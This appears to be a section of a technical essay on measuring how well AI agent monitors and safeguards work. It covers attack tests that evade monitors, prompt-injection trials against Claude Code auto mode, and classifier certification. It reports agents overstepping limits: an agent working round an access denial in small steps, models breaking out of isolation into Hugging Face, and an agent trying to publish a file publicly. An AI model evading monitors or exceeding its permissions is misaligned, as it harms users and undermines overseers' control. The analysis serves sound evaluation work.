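A developer can also run the judge several times and combine the verdicts. If each run has probability p of blocking a harmful action and the runs are independent, a majority of three blocks it with probability

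p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three runs block the action, and the second covers the case where exactly two do. The table compares this rule with a stricter one that blocks the action if any of the three runs does.

| Chance that one run blocks the harmful action | Majority of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
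| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes a judge more accurate on actions it usually gets right and less accurate on actions it usually gets wrong, so the overall effect depends on the mix of actions. Suppose that out of 100 harmful actions, a judge blocks 80 with probability 0.9 each and 20 with probability 0.4 each. A single run blocks 80 on average, while a majority of three blocks about 85. With a very large number of runs, the majority would block all of the first 80 and none of the other 20, for a total of 80. If only 20 of the actions were blocked with probability 0.9 and the other 80 with probability 0.4, a majority of three would lower the average number blocked from 50 to about 48.

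Yagubyan calculated that 11 votes were needed, on average, to match the verdict from 50 runs with 95% probability. That verdict is the judge's usual one, which may be wrong. Voting reduces random errors, but if the judge is usually wrong about an input, voting makes the wrong verdict more likely. Zhang and Martinez also found that ten repeated judgments from the same judge gave less information than two independent ones.

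Blocking on any of three runs would catch about 96 of the 100 actions in the first example, but it could also cause more false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% could rise to about 1.2% if the errors were independent, though it would stay at 0.4% if the judge always blocked the same harmless actions. Either way of combining verdicts also triples the computation unless the software stops once the outcome is clear.

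### Whether non-determinism is the real objection

When Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison objected to using AI to protect agents against planted instructions because such protections are "non-deterministic by nature". He preferred a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network deterministically (Willison 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

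A language model can be made to give the same output for the same input, so "by nature" goes too far. Six months before that claim, Willison (2025) reported on a Thinking Machines study that made a language model run deterministically. Storing and reusing verdicts would also make any judge repeatable on identical inputs, but it would not correct the judge's mistakes.

If Anthropic's judge were fully repeatable, it would presumably still miss about 17% of actions like the 52 in Anthropic's test, and it would miss the same ones every time. This could help an attacker, because a command that worked once would work again in the same context, whereas a judge whose verdicts varied might block it the next time.

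Willison's own post contains an example of an error that repeatability would not fix. Auto mode's default instructions let an agent install packages that a project already lists. Willison noted that this would not protect users against a compromised package, such as the one in that morning's attack involving the software library LiteLLM. A judge that followed those instructions perfectly would allow the installation every time.

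Willison is still right to trust the sandbox more for restricting files and network access, because code that applies an exact condition can be proved correct. A monitor must give repeatable verdicts on forbidden writes to block them all, but repeatability isn't enough, because a monitor may allow every forbidden write each time.

A repeatable judge that blocks 200 known attacks in a test will block those exact inputs again as long as the model and its setup stay the same. One successful test does not guarantee this for a judge whose verdicts vary. Even for a repeatable judge, the guarantee has limited use because the input normally includes the conversation, so an attack will seldom arrive in exactly the form the developer tested.

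The larger benefit of a repeatable judge is for audit and debugging. After an incident, investigators can give it the logged input, confirm that it reaches the same verdict, and then remove parts of the input to find out what caused it. Developers can also see the effect of editing the judge's instructions, because every changed verdict results from the edit. If verdicts vary between identical runs, developers have to run both versions several times to separate the effect of the edit from chance. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of equivalent rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when nothing was reworded, so the rewording itself may have had little effect.

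## What attack testing can show about a monitor

Labelled tests and calibrated thresholds rely on the mix of harmful cases staying fixed. An adaptive attacker deliberately changes that mix by choosing inputs in response to how the monitor behaves.

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of 100 kinds of attack, and the monitor catches 99 kinds every time but always misses the other one. Its measured miss rate is 1%. An attacker who discovers the weak spot will use only that kind of attack, which raises the miss rate to 100%. In general, if the monitor misses a share m_i of the attacks of kind i, and those attacks make up a share w_i of the total, its overall miss rate is

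Σ w_i × m_i

Testers can measure the miss rate m_i for each kind of attack they think of, but attackers choose the share w_i of each kind and can invent kinds that the test did not include. The monitor therefore has no single miss rate under attack, and testers could not find one by running a larger test of the same design.

A universal claim does not depend on the mix. If the proof of the folder rule holds, m_i is zero for every way of attempting a forbidden write, so the total is zero whatever the values of w_i. To succeed, an attacker has to make one of the proof's assumptions false. Attack testing can reveal assumptions that an attacker could break, as it did for Tether.

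### One monitor with miss rates from 0.2% to 23%

In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much a monitor's miss rate can change when only the attacks change. They tested a monitor that OpenAI formerly used in production. It runs on GPT-5.4, reads the record of an agent's session after it ends, and flags suspicious sessions for human review. Each of the 30 tasks paired an ordinary request with a harmful goal, such as weakening an organisation's security settings. The table shows the share of successful attacks that the monitor failed to flag.

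| Source of the attacks | Misses at the first level of effort | Highest miss rate found |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions written for earlier work | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Instructions improved over two rounds | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| Further training of the attacking model | 5.1% | 20.8% |
| Repeated rewriting of recorded attacks | 18.7% | 23.0% |

If the team had used only the instructions from earlier work, it would have found a miss rate of at most 0.5% and might have called the monitor robust. The higher miss rates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the 23.0% rate is 11% to 37%), but even 11% is many times higher than 0.5%. The team developed every attack against substitute monitors, without feedback from the real one, so attackers who could observe the real monitor's verdicts might do better.

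The monitor's miss rate varied widely between goals, which the averages don't show. For one harmful goal, it missed 74% of the rewritten attacks and none from the specially trained model. For another, it missed a third of the trained model's attacks and none of the rewritten ones. An attacker with both methods would choose the better one for each goal. Results also varied between settings. In a second set of tasks, on software development, at most 0.7% of the trained model's attacks got past the monitor, compared with up to 16.2% of the rewritten ones.

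None of these figures is the monitor's miss rate in use, and the 23.0% could be too high because the team did not rerun the rewritten attacks. It relied on a language model to judge whether they would still have worked. A test can also make a monitor look better than it is. Agents told to attack sometimes repeat the wording of their instructions, which gives the monitor a clue it might not get in real use.

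Real failures can also take forms that no test included. Griffin and colleagues cite an incident in which an Anthropic model attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise after wrongly describing them as simulated. When Anthropic later ran its monitor on the records, the model's mistaken reasoning made the monitor more likely to classify the actions as permitted. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with that reasoning included and about 50% without it.

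Developers who want to draw conclusions about real use need what Griffin and colleagues call a legitimacy argument, an explicit reason why the test attacks are informative about real ones. Developers often argue that the test attacks are harsher than anything the monitor will face. They can then dismiss a high miss rate by calling the attacks unrealistic, while a low miss rate proves little if the attacks were actually mild. Griffin and colleagues regard this as an open problem. A developer could at least commit before testing to how it will interpret a high miss rate.

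### Finding and repairing misses in auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of two outside tests of auto mode. In one, a two-week exercise by Apollo Research, testers inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered general failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, Anthropic strengthened the judge, and Apollo then retested it on a separate set that Anthropic never saw.

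On the unseen attacks, the new judge caught about half of those the old judge had missed, so the repairs carried over to some new cases. It also missed about 2% of the attacks the old judge had caught. If the old judge missed 12 of 100 unseen attacks, the new one would catch about 6 of those but miss about 2 of the other 88, leaving about 8 misses. Anthropic reports a similar fall, from 12% to 7%, for the shared and unseen sets together.

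The new misses show that a repair can also create gaps, which a developer will not find by retesting only the attacks that used to succeed. Anthropic strengthened the judge mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research's account of the exercise, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), warns that too much information raises costs and gives attackers more chances to plant instructions.

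Anthropic does not give the number of attacks, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the 7%. Even if they could, the interval would apply only to attacks like Apollo's. The unseen set tested whether the repairs worked on other attacks from the same team, but an adaptive attacker would study the repaired judge and look for what it still misses. To measure how well the judge handles such an attacker, Apollo would need to develop new attacks against the repaired version, which Anthropic's account does not describe.

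### No successes in 720 attempts

The other test measured resistance to instructions planted in content that an agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode.

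If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, the 95% upper limit on its attack success rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/720), or 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent cases and the limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4%. The 4% limit is safer to quote because Anthropic has not published how much outcomes varied within scenarios. Both limits apply only to scenarios like the 72 in the test.

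These limits apply to the agent and its safeguards together, and the test provides little evidence about the monitor. Trajectory Labs also ran the attacks with automatic review switched off, and did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with review |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
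| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For the Claude models, 0.09% is about 2 successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so it had almost nothing to stop. If auto mode faced two attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and stopped both, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 78%. Even if auto mode had no effect, a second run of 2,160 attempts would produce no successes about 13% of the time, assuming independent attempts.

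The Codex results are worse for the user but more informative about the monitor. OpenAI's review cut successful attacks from about 137 of 720 to 42, stopping roughly two thirds of those that would have worked. To test a monitor, developers need attacks that regularly get past the agent. They could use a weaker agent or, as Apollo did, insert harmful actions directly into the record.

Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among the three tested, rather than against auto mode. The result therefore shows how well attacks designed for one model transfer to others, and an attacker who targets the newer models and their monitor may do much better. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, in what he called a small sample. *Claude Code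 can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. The two results are compatible because Rehberger chose different inputs.

### Certifying a region inside a classifier

No test can cover every attack, so some researchers have tried to prove universal claims about classifiers. Such claims are hard even to state because nobody has an exact definition of harmful text. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) replaces the definition with a region inside the classifier.

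A classifier of this kind turns a text into a long list of numbers, x₁ to x_d, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Its last step multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b)

The function σ always rises as the sum rises. The researchers ran 10,000 texts labelled as harmful through the classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. They then asked whether every point in the box, including points that match none of the texts, scores above the threshold for blocking.

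To find out whether all of the infinitely many points in a box score above the threshold, it is enough to check the one with the lowest score. The score is a weighted sum, so that point has the smallest allowed value in each coordinate with a positive weight and the largest in each coordinate with a negative weight.

For example, a classifier might give two coordinates weights of 2 and −1, with a constant of zero and a threshold of 0.5. If the first coordinate ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the worst point is (1, 1). Its sum is 1 and its score is 0.73, so the classifier blocks everything in the box. If the first coordinate can go down to 0, the worst point is (0, 1), with a sum of −1 and a score of 0.27, so the classifier has a hole in that box.

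The researchers trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. All three had holes at both thresholds tested, whether the researchers drew one large box or several small ones. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test, which supports a claim that it misses fewer than 3% of such texts, but not that it misses none.

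The holes are not very surprising, because some of the 10,000 harmful texts already scored far below the threshold. The lowest score from the Llama classifier was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. A single box around all the texts includes these misses, so it was bound to fail the check. Scoring the 10,000 texts would have been enough to refute the claim that the classifier blocks all harmful text. The method would add more if a box passed, because the proof would then cover untested points.

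Even then, it is doubtful that the box represents real harmful text. For the Llama classifier, only 23% of harmful texts not used to draw the box fell inside it, or at most 28% with several boxes. A proof about the box would therefore not cover most new harmful text. For GPT-2, the single box contained 83% of the harmful texts but also many harmless ones. A hole may also contain only points that no text produces, since nobody knows how to turn a point back into text.

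Such a proof covers the classifier's last step but not the many layers that turn text into a point. An attacker can also get around it by wording a harmful text so that its point lands outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted smooth probability distributions to the harmful points and calculated the share of each distribution that scores above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These rates apply only to the fitted distributions. On real text, the Llama classifier caught 100 of 100 harmful texts and the BERT classifier caught 86, which suggests that the distributions describe real harmful texts poorly.

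### A theoretical limit on filtering

A result from cryptography limits what any filter can guarantee. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which their maker can prepare quickly but anyone else must solve through a set number of steps done in sequence. The researchers build a model that looks for a puzzle hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt, solves it and follows the instruction inside. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

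This theorem depends on four conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internals when it judges a prompt.
- Harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in.
- The model is one that the researchers specially constructed to solve the puzzle and obey.

Further versions drop the speed condition by letting the model and the attacker use cryptographic keys. Another theorem covers filters that check a model's output and holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise, for example in a complex business plan whose bad effects appear only later. The proof defines harm so that no efficient filter can detect it.

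The theorems rule out a general method for producing an efficient and reliable filter for every possible model. They do not show that any existing model has such hidden behaviour, and they give no miss rate for any existing monitor. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that external filters cannot achieve safety, which goes beyond their proofs. They also point out that weaknesses in cryptography that first seemed contrived have led to real attacks, which is a reason for caution. A later paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), states the result more narrowly, as one about constructed models and particular settings.

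The conditions often fail for a coding agent. An LLM judge may be about as large as the agent it checks, so it may not be much faster. Many harmful actions are also easy to recognise when they happen, even if the prompt that caused them was not. For example, the sandbox blocks a write outside the project folder because its path is forbidden, however well an attacker hid the instruction that caused it.

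### What an effort claim needs

Attack testing can support an effort claim if the claim specifies who attacked, for how long, with what access and what counted as success.

| Test | Who attacked | Time | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's test of auto mode | An AI safety company | Two weeks | Real coding sessions in which to insert attacks | 12% missed, then 7% after repairs |
| Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode | Outside testers commissioned by Anthropic | Not stated | An older Claude model on which to tune attacks | No successes in 720 attempts per model |
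| Griffin and colleagues' test of OpenAI's monitor | AISI researchers | At least several weeks | The monitor's instructions and substitute monitors | Up to 23.0% missed |

A successful attack shows how much effort is enough to get past a monitor. The AISI team had limited success for several weeks before it found three different ways past OpenAI's monitor. A skilled team with similar access can therefore do this within weeks, though another team might be faster. If the test had ended after two weeks, it could have led to a very different claim.

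Developers would prefer to claim that an attacker needs at least a certain amount of effort, but that claim is much harder to support. One team's failure shows only that this team did not succeed. A stronger test would give several independent teams the same access and deadline. If ten teams all failed to evade the monitor in a week, the 95% upper limit on the share of such teams that could succeed in that time would be 26%. Bringing the limit below 10% would take 29 teams, all of them failing. The sample size is the number of teams, so thousands of attempts by a single team would not lower the limit. The teams would also have to be as skilled and well equipped as the attackers the developer is worried about.

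Testers can also track how the effort needed to bypass a safeguard changes. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, so the increase supports a stronger claim about how much effort an attack takes, but not a claim that every attack will fail.

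The value of an effort claim also depends on how many attacks have to succeed. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, describes an exercise that attacked Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents. The tester, an AI researcher with experience of prompting but not of security, could get past monitors from six months earlier "extremely easily", and estimated a success rate of about 20% against a newer monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6. If ten attacks each had an independent 20% chance of getting through, the monitor would almost certainly catch at least one, but there would be an 89% chance that at least one got through. METR concludes that the monitoring would very likely catch some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but would not catch them all.

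A claim about how much effort it takes to defeat a monitor can suddenly become outdated. The first attacker may need weeks to find a weakness, but once somebody publishes the method, others may need only minutes to copy it. A result for one model may also not hold for its successor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. Apollo Research therefore plans to repeat its attack tests when developers release new versions of a monitor or when the risks from the models increase.

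## What records of monitors in use show

Testers choose the cases in a labelled test or an attack test, so the results may not carry over to real use. Records from real use avoid this problem, but developers usually know only what the monitor blocked, not which of the actions it allowed were harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI have published such records, and Anthropic has also run a large experiment that imitates real use.

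### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's comparison of its judge with human reviewers used 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

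The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands (143), and auto mode's judge blocked 89% (937). The judge blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the judge allowed, so chance can't explain the difference. These results support the claim that the judge blocks more than testers do, but only for clearly dangerous commands in a test environment.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed flat. The drop fits earlier research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

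The testers may have been more or less careful than real users, because they had no project of their own to protect but knew that someone was watching. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. The 97% rate suggests inattention but doesn't measure it, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

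The 89% is the judge's recall on "clearly dangerous" commands. Many harmful commands are not clearly dangerous, so the figure does not give its recall in real use. Willison (2026), who accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download looks like routine setup, but the downloaded program steals data.

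Anthropic also doesn't give the number of different commands in the experiment. If there were only nine, for example, and the judge always gave the same verdict on each, a miss rate of 11% could come from a single command that it always allowed, and the 1,053 verdicts would be weak evidence of how it handles other commands. Anthropic doesn't report false alarms either, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

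Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve customers) themselves. Its *Choose a permission mode* also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. This advice is consistent with the experiment, because an 11% miss rate is too high when one mistake could destroy a customer database. But the experiment doesn't show that human review would be good enough either, since even early in a session the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The advice relies on people looking much more carefully at a few important actions than at a stream of routine ones, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

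### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, from a reversible change in the user's own workspace (0), through deleting rows from a production database (7), to irreversible harm to the whole company (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

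Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. Both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline also flags. The invented numbers below describe two modes that are equally safe.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
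| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Total flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The pipeline might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, for example, a blocked attempt counts as a reason for review. Longer sessions also give it more to flag. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Anthropic has not published how the pipeline chooses sessions or how many it flagged in each mode, so readers can't correct for the selection or calculate a confidence interval.

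The model that graded the sessions may have made the same mistakes as the judge. If it also took a vague remark as consent, it would have recorded the harm as requested and left the session out of the 2.4%. The grader would make this mistake in manual sessions too, but probably less often, because actions in those sessions did not have to look authorised to a model before they ran. Anthropic could measure this effect by having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

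Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode but switches to checking each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm than auto mode sessions. Suppose that 60% of the flagged manual sessions and 23% of the flagged auto mode sessions involved production systems, and that in both modes 10.5% of these production sessions ended in serious harm and no other flagged sessions did. The overall shares ending in serious harm would again be 6.3% and 2.4%.

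This may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, and milder harm can happen without access to production systems. The people who choose each mode may also differ. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. Watchful users may therefore have prevented some of the harm avoided in auto mode.

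Like the experiment with testers, the comparison makes it more likely that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, and it uses real work. It does not establish that auto mode prevents more than half of serious harm. Anthropic could have gotten a much better estimate during the August rollout by giving randomly chosen users the new default first and grading a random sample of all sessions from both groups.

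### What a count of alerts leaves out

The number of actions a monitor flags or blocks is the easiest record to publish, but it includes false alarms. Vorwerck reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, and takes this as evidence that the judge is "doing real work". If errors are independent, the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March gives a session with 26 judged actions a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto could therefore have seen the same figure even if its agents had never attempted anything harmful.

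Descriptions of individual blocks are more informative. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and the judge blocked the attempt. Such cases show that the judge sometimes prevents serious harm, but not how often it fails to.

OpenAI has published a much larger record from monitoring the coding agents its own staff use. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. The latest version, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, has access to the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning. It reviews each session within 30 minutes after the session ends, so it can alert people to a harmful action but cannot block it. Less than 0.1% of traffic was not covered, which could still be nearly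 20,000 sessions out of 20 million. The uncovered sessions came mainly from unusual or local setups, so they are not a random sample.

About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried to get round it by building a suspicious command in small, harmless-looking steps. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this, and rewording them made such incidents rarer. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues a plan of its own.

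This record puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Even if every moderate alert was false, the rate would be 1,000 in 20 million sessions, or one in 20,000. The record also shows that people could review every alert, since there were only about seven a day. But it doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many sessions should have triggered an alert. If there were exactly 1,000 alerts and all were justified, every row of the table would produce the same published record.

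| Sessions with real misbehaviour | Flagged | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 99% |

The absence of top-severity alerts has the same weakness. By the rule of three, no alerts in 20 million sessions gives a 95% upper limit on the alert rate of about one in 6.7 million sessions. To get a limit on the rate of scheming, OpenAI would have to divide this by the monitor's recall for scheming, which is unknown and could be low because a scheming agent would try to make its session look ordinary.

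OpenAI's best evidence about misses is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. Tarre does not say how many reports there were. If there were 20, and they were a random sample of misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 14%. But employees report what they notice, and a monitor probably finds the same conspicuous cases easiest. Suppose that half of all misbehaviour is conspicuous, that the monitor catches all of that half and nothing else, and that employees notice only conspicuous cases. The monitor would then flag every interaction they reported and still miss half of all misbehaviour.

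OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on real traffic without more targeted tests. The monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects. In attack tests by Griffin and colleagues, a monitor that OpenAI used previously, also built on GPT-5.4, missed up to 23.0% of attacks.

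OpenAI could get some of the missing evidence by having independent reviewers label a random sample of unflagged sessions. If they found no misbehaviour in 3,000 sessions, the 95% upper limit on the share missed would be 0.1%, or 20,000 of 20 million sessions. That would rule out the last row of the table but not the first two. Reviewers would need to find no misbehaviour in about 60,000 sessions to show that the monitor had missed at most 1,000. If all the alerts were justified, that would be at most half of the misbehaviour.

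Such a review would require OpenAI to relax its practice of showing people only the sessions that appear problematic. That practice is partly meant to limit how much of its employees' work reviewers read.

A quiet record also applies only to the setting it came from. The March record covered ordinary coding work. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public systems, OpenAI models broke out of isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team had seen related behaviour in late May, but OpenAI uncovered the full activity only after a security alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Even a monitor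 with perfect recall cannot prevent harm if people do not understand its alerts or act on them.

### Rules as people write them

Records from use matter for rule checks too, because users write many of the rules. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets matching commands run without asking the user for approval. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. The last two figures appear to be shares of all active users. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, the 43% would be about 21% of active users.

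A rule that allows any Python command allows almost everything, because Python code can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs. Even a valid proof that Claude Code applies such a rule correctly would exclude almost no harmful actions.

Some rules are broader than they look. A rule meant to permit work on the main branch might allow "git", followed by anything, followed by "main". Anthropic warns that this pattern also matches an option that makes git run another program of the agent's choosing.

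Many users go further and avoid prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with those checks off. One reason is that narrow rules take work to write. A manager at Garner Health, another company in Vorwerck's article, describes the tedium of repeatedly adding approved commands by hand, then seeing slightly different ones rejected.

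Broad rules also complicate the comparison of flagged sessions. Sessions that Anthropic counted as manually approved may include commands that a broad rule allowed and nobody read. Auto mode suspends such rules and sends the commands to the judge, so part of the gap between 6.3% and 2.4% may come from reviewing more commands rather than reviewing them better. Narrow allow rules remain active in auto mode, and Anthropic cautions that they can let through a destructive variant of a command without the judge seeing it. Users can turn on a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the judge.

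These figures concern allow rules, which users write to reduce interruptions, so they don't show that deny rules work badly. An administrator can set deny rules that individual users cannot override. According to Vorwerck, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything inside it. Anthropic has not published how often deny rules fail to match a command they were meant to stop. A developer who wants to compare a rule check with a judge needs that rate for the rules people actually use, because a well-written rule in a test may be much stricter than a typical user's rule.

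### A hard deny enforced by a model

Auto mode has a category of prohibitions called "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic says the judge is designed never to approve these actions. A user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, hard denies are written in ordinary prose that the judge reads, so they are not a rule check. A regular deny rule is one, because it blocks a matching command before the judge is consulted.

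| | Hard deny | Deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A description in ordinary language | The name of a tool, often with a text pattern |
| What applies it | The judge | Claude Code's ordinary software |
| How it can fail | The judge does not recognise an action as a case of the prohibition | The agent writes the command in a form that the pattern doesn't match |
| Claim it can support | The judge misses fewer than a stated share of prohibited actions | Every command that matches the pattern is blocked |

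With a hard deny, neither a user's request nor an exception in the settings should change the verdict. Other prohibitions in auto mode are "soft", so a user can override them by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" permits a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. Even with a hard deny, the judge still has to identify that a command would send secrets to an outsider, and it can get that wrong.

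Hard denies could still reduce misses considerably, because mistaken consent caused most of the misses Anthropic examined. They can also cover prohibitions that are hard to express as text patterns. The manager at Garner Health told auto mode not to approve actions that communicate with other people, such as emails and Slack messages. A deny rule that matches text would have to list every tool and command that can send a message.

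Users can also accidentally remove the built-in hard deny on sending data out, by writing their own list without the marker that keeps the default entries. Even with the right settings, a developer who says auto mode "never" approves such actions is describing its instructions rather than its measured behaviour. Anthropic has not published a separate miss rate for hard denies. The closest figure is from its March test, in which an earlier version of the judge missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out.

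## Combining a rule check with a model-based monitor

Developers often run two monitors so that each can catch what the other misses. If each misses 10% of harmful commands, a command gets through only when both miss it, and the misses are independent, then 1% of harmful commands get through. The share is usually higher because a command that is hard for one monitor to recognise tends to be hard for the other too, so the misses aren't independent.

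### Why two miss rates cannot be multiplied

Anthropic's comparison of its judge with 1,053 paid testers shows this dependence, although the second monitor was a person rather than a rule. Anthropic published how many dangerous commands each monitor blocked and how many only one of the two blocked. Subtraction gives the remaining counts in the table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
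|---|---|---|---|
| Judge blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Judge allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers approved 86% of all dangerous commands, but 95% of those that the judge allowed (110 of 116). If their misses had been independent, the testers and the judge would have missed about 100 of the same commands instead of 110. Assuming the sessions were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the judge's would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

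Multiplying two monitors' miss rates can greatly underestimate how often both miss. Suppose that 10 of every 100 harmful commands are hard to recognise. Both monitors always catch the other 90, and each has a 50% chance of missing any hard one. Each monitor then misses 5% of harmful commands overall, and multiplying these rates gives 0.25%. But both monitors miss a quarter of the hard commands, so 2.5% of harmful commands get through, ten times the product, even though their verdicts on any particular command are independent.

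In general, the probability that both monitors miss a randomly chosen harmful command is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the overall miss rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each monitor misses a particular command. The covariance, which developers rarely know, measures how much those chances rise and fall together from one command to the next. It can be negative if the commands that are hard for one monitor are easy for the other, and then the rate at which both miss is lower than the product p_A p_B.

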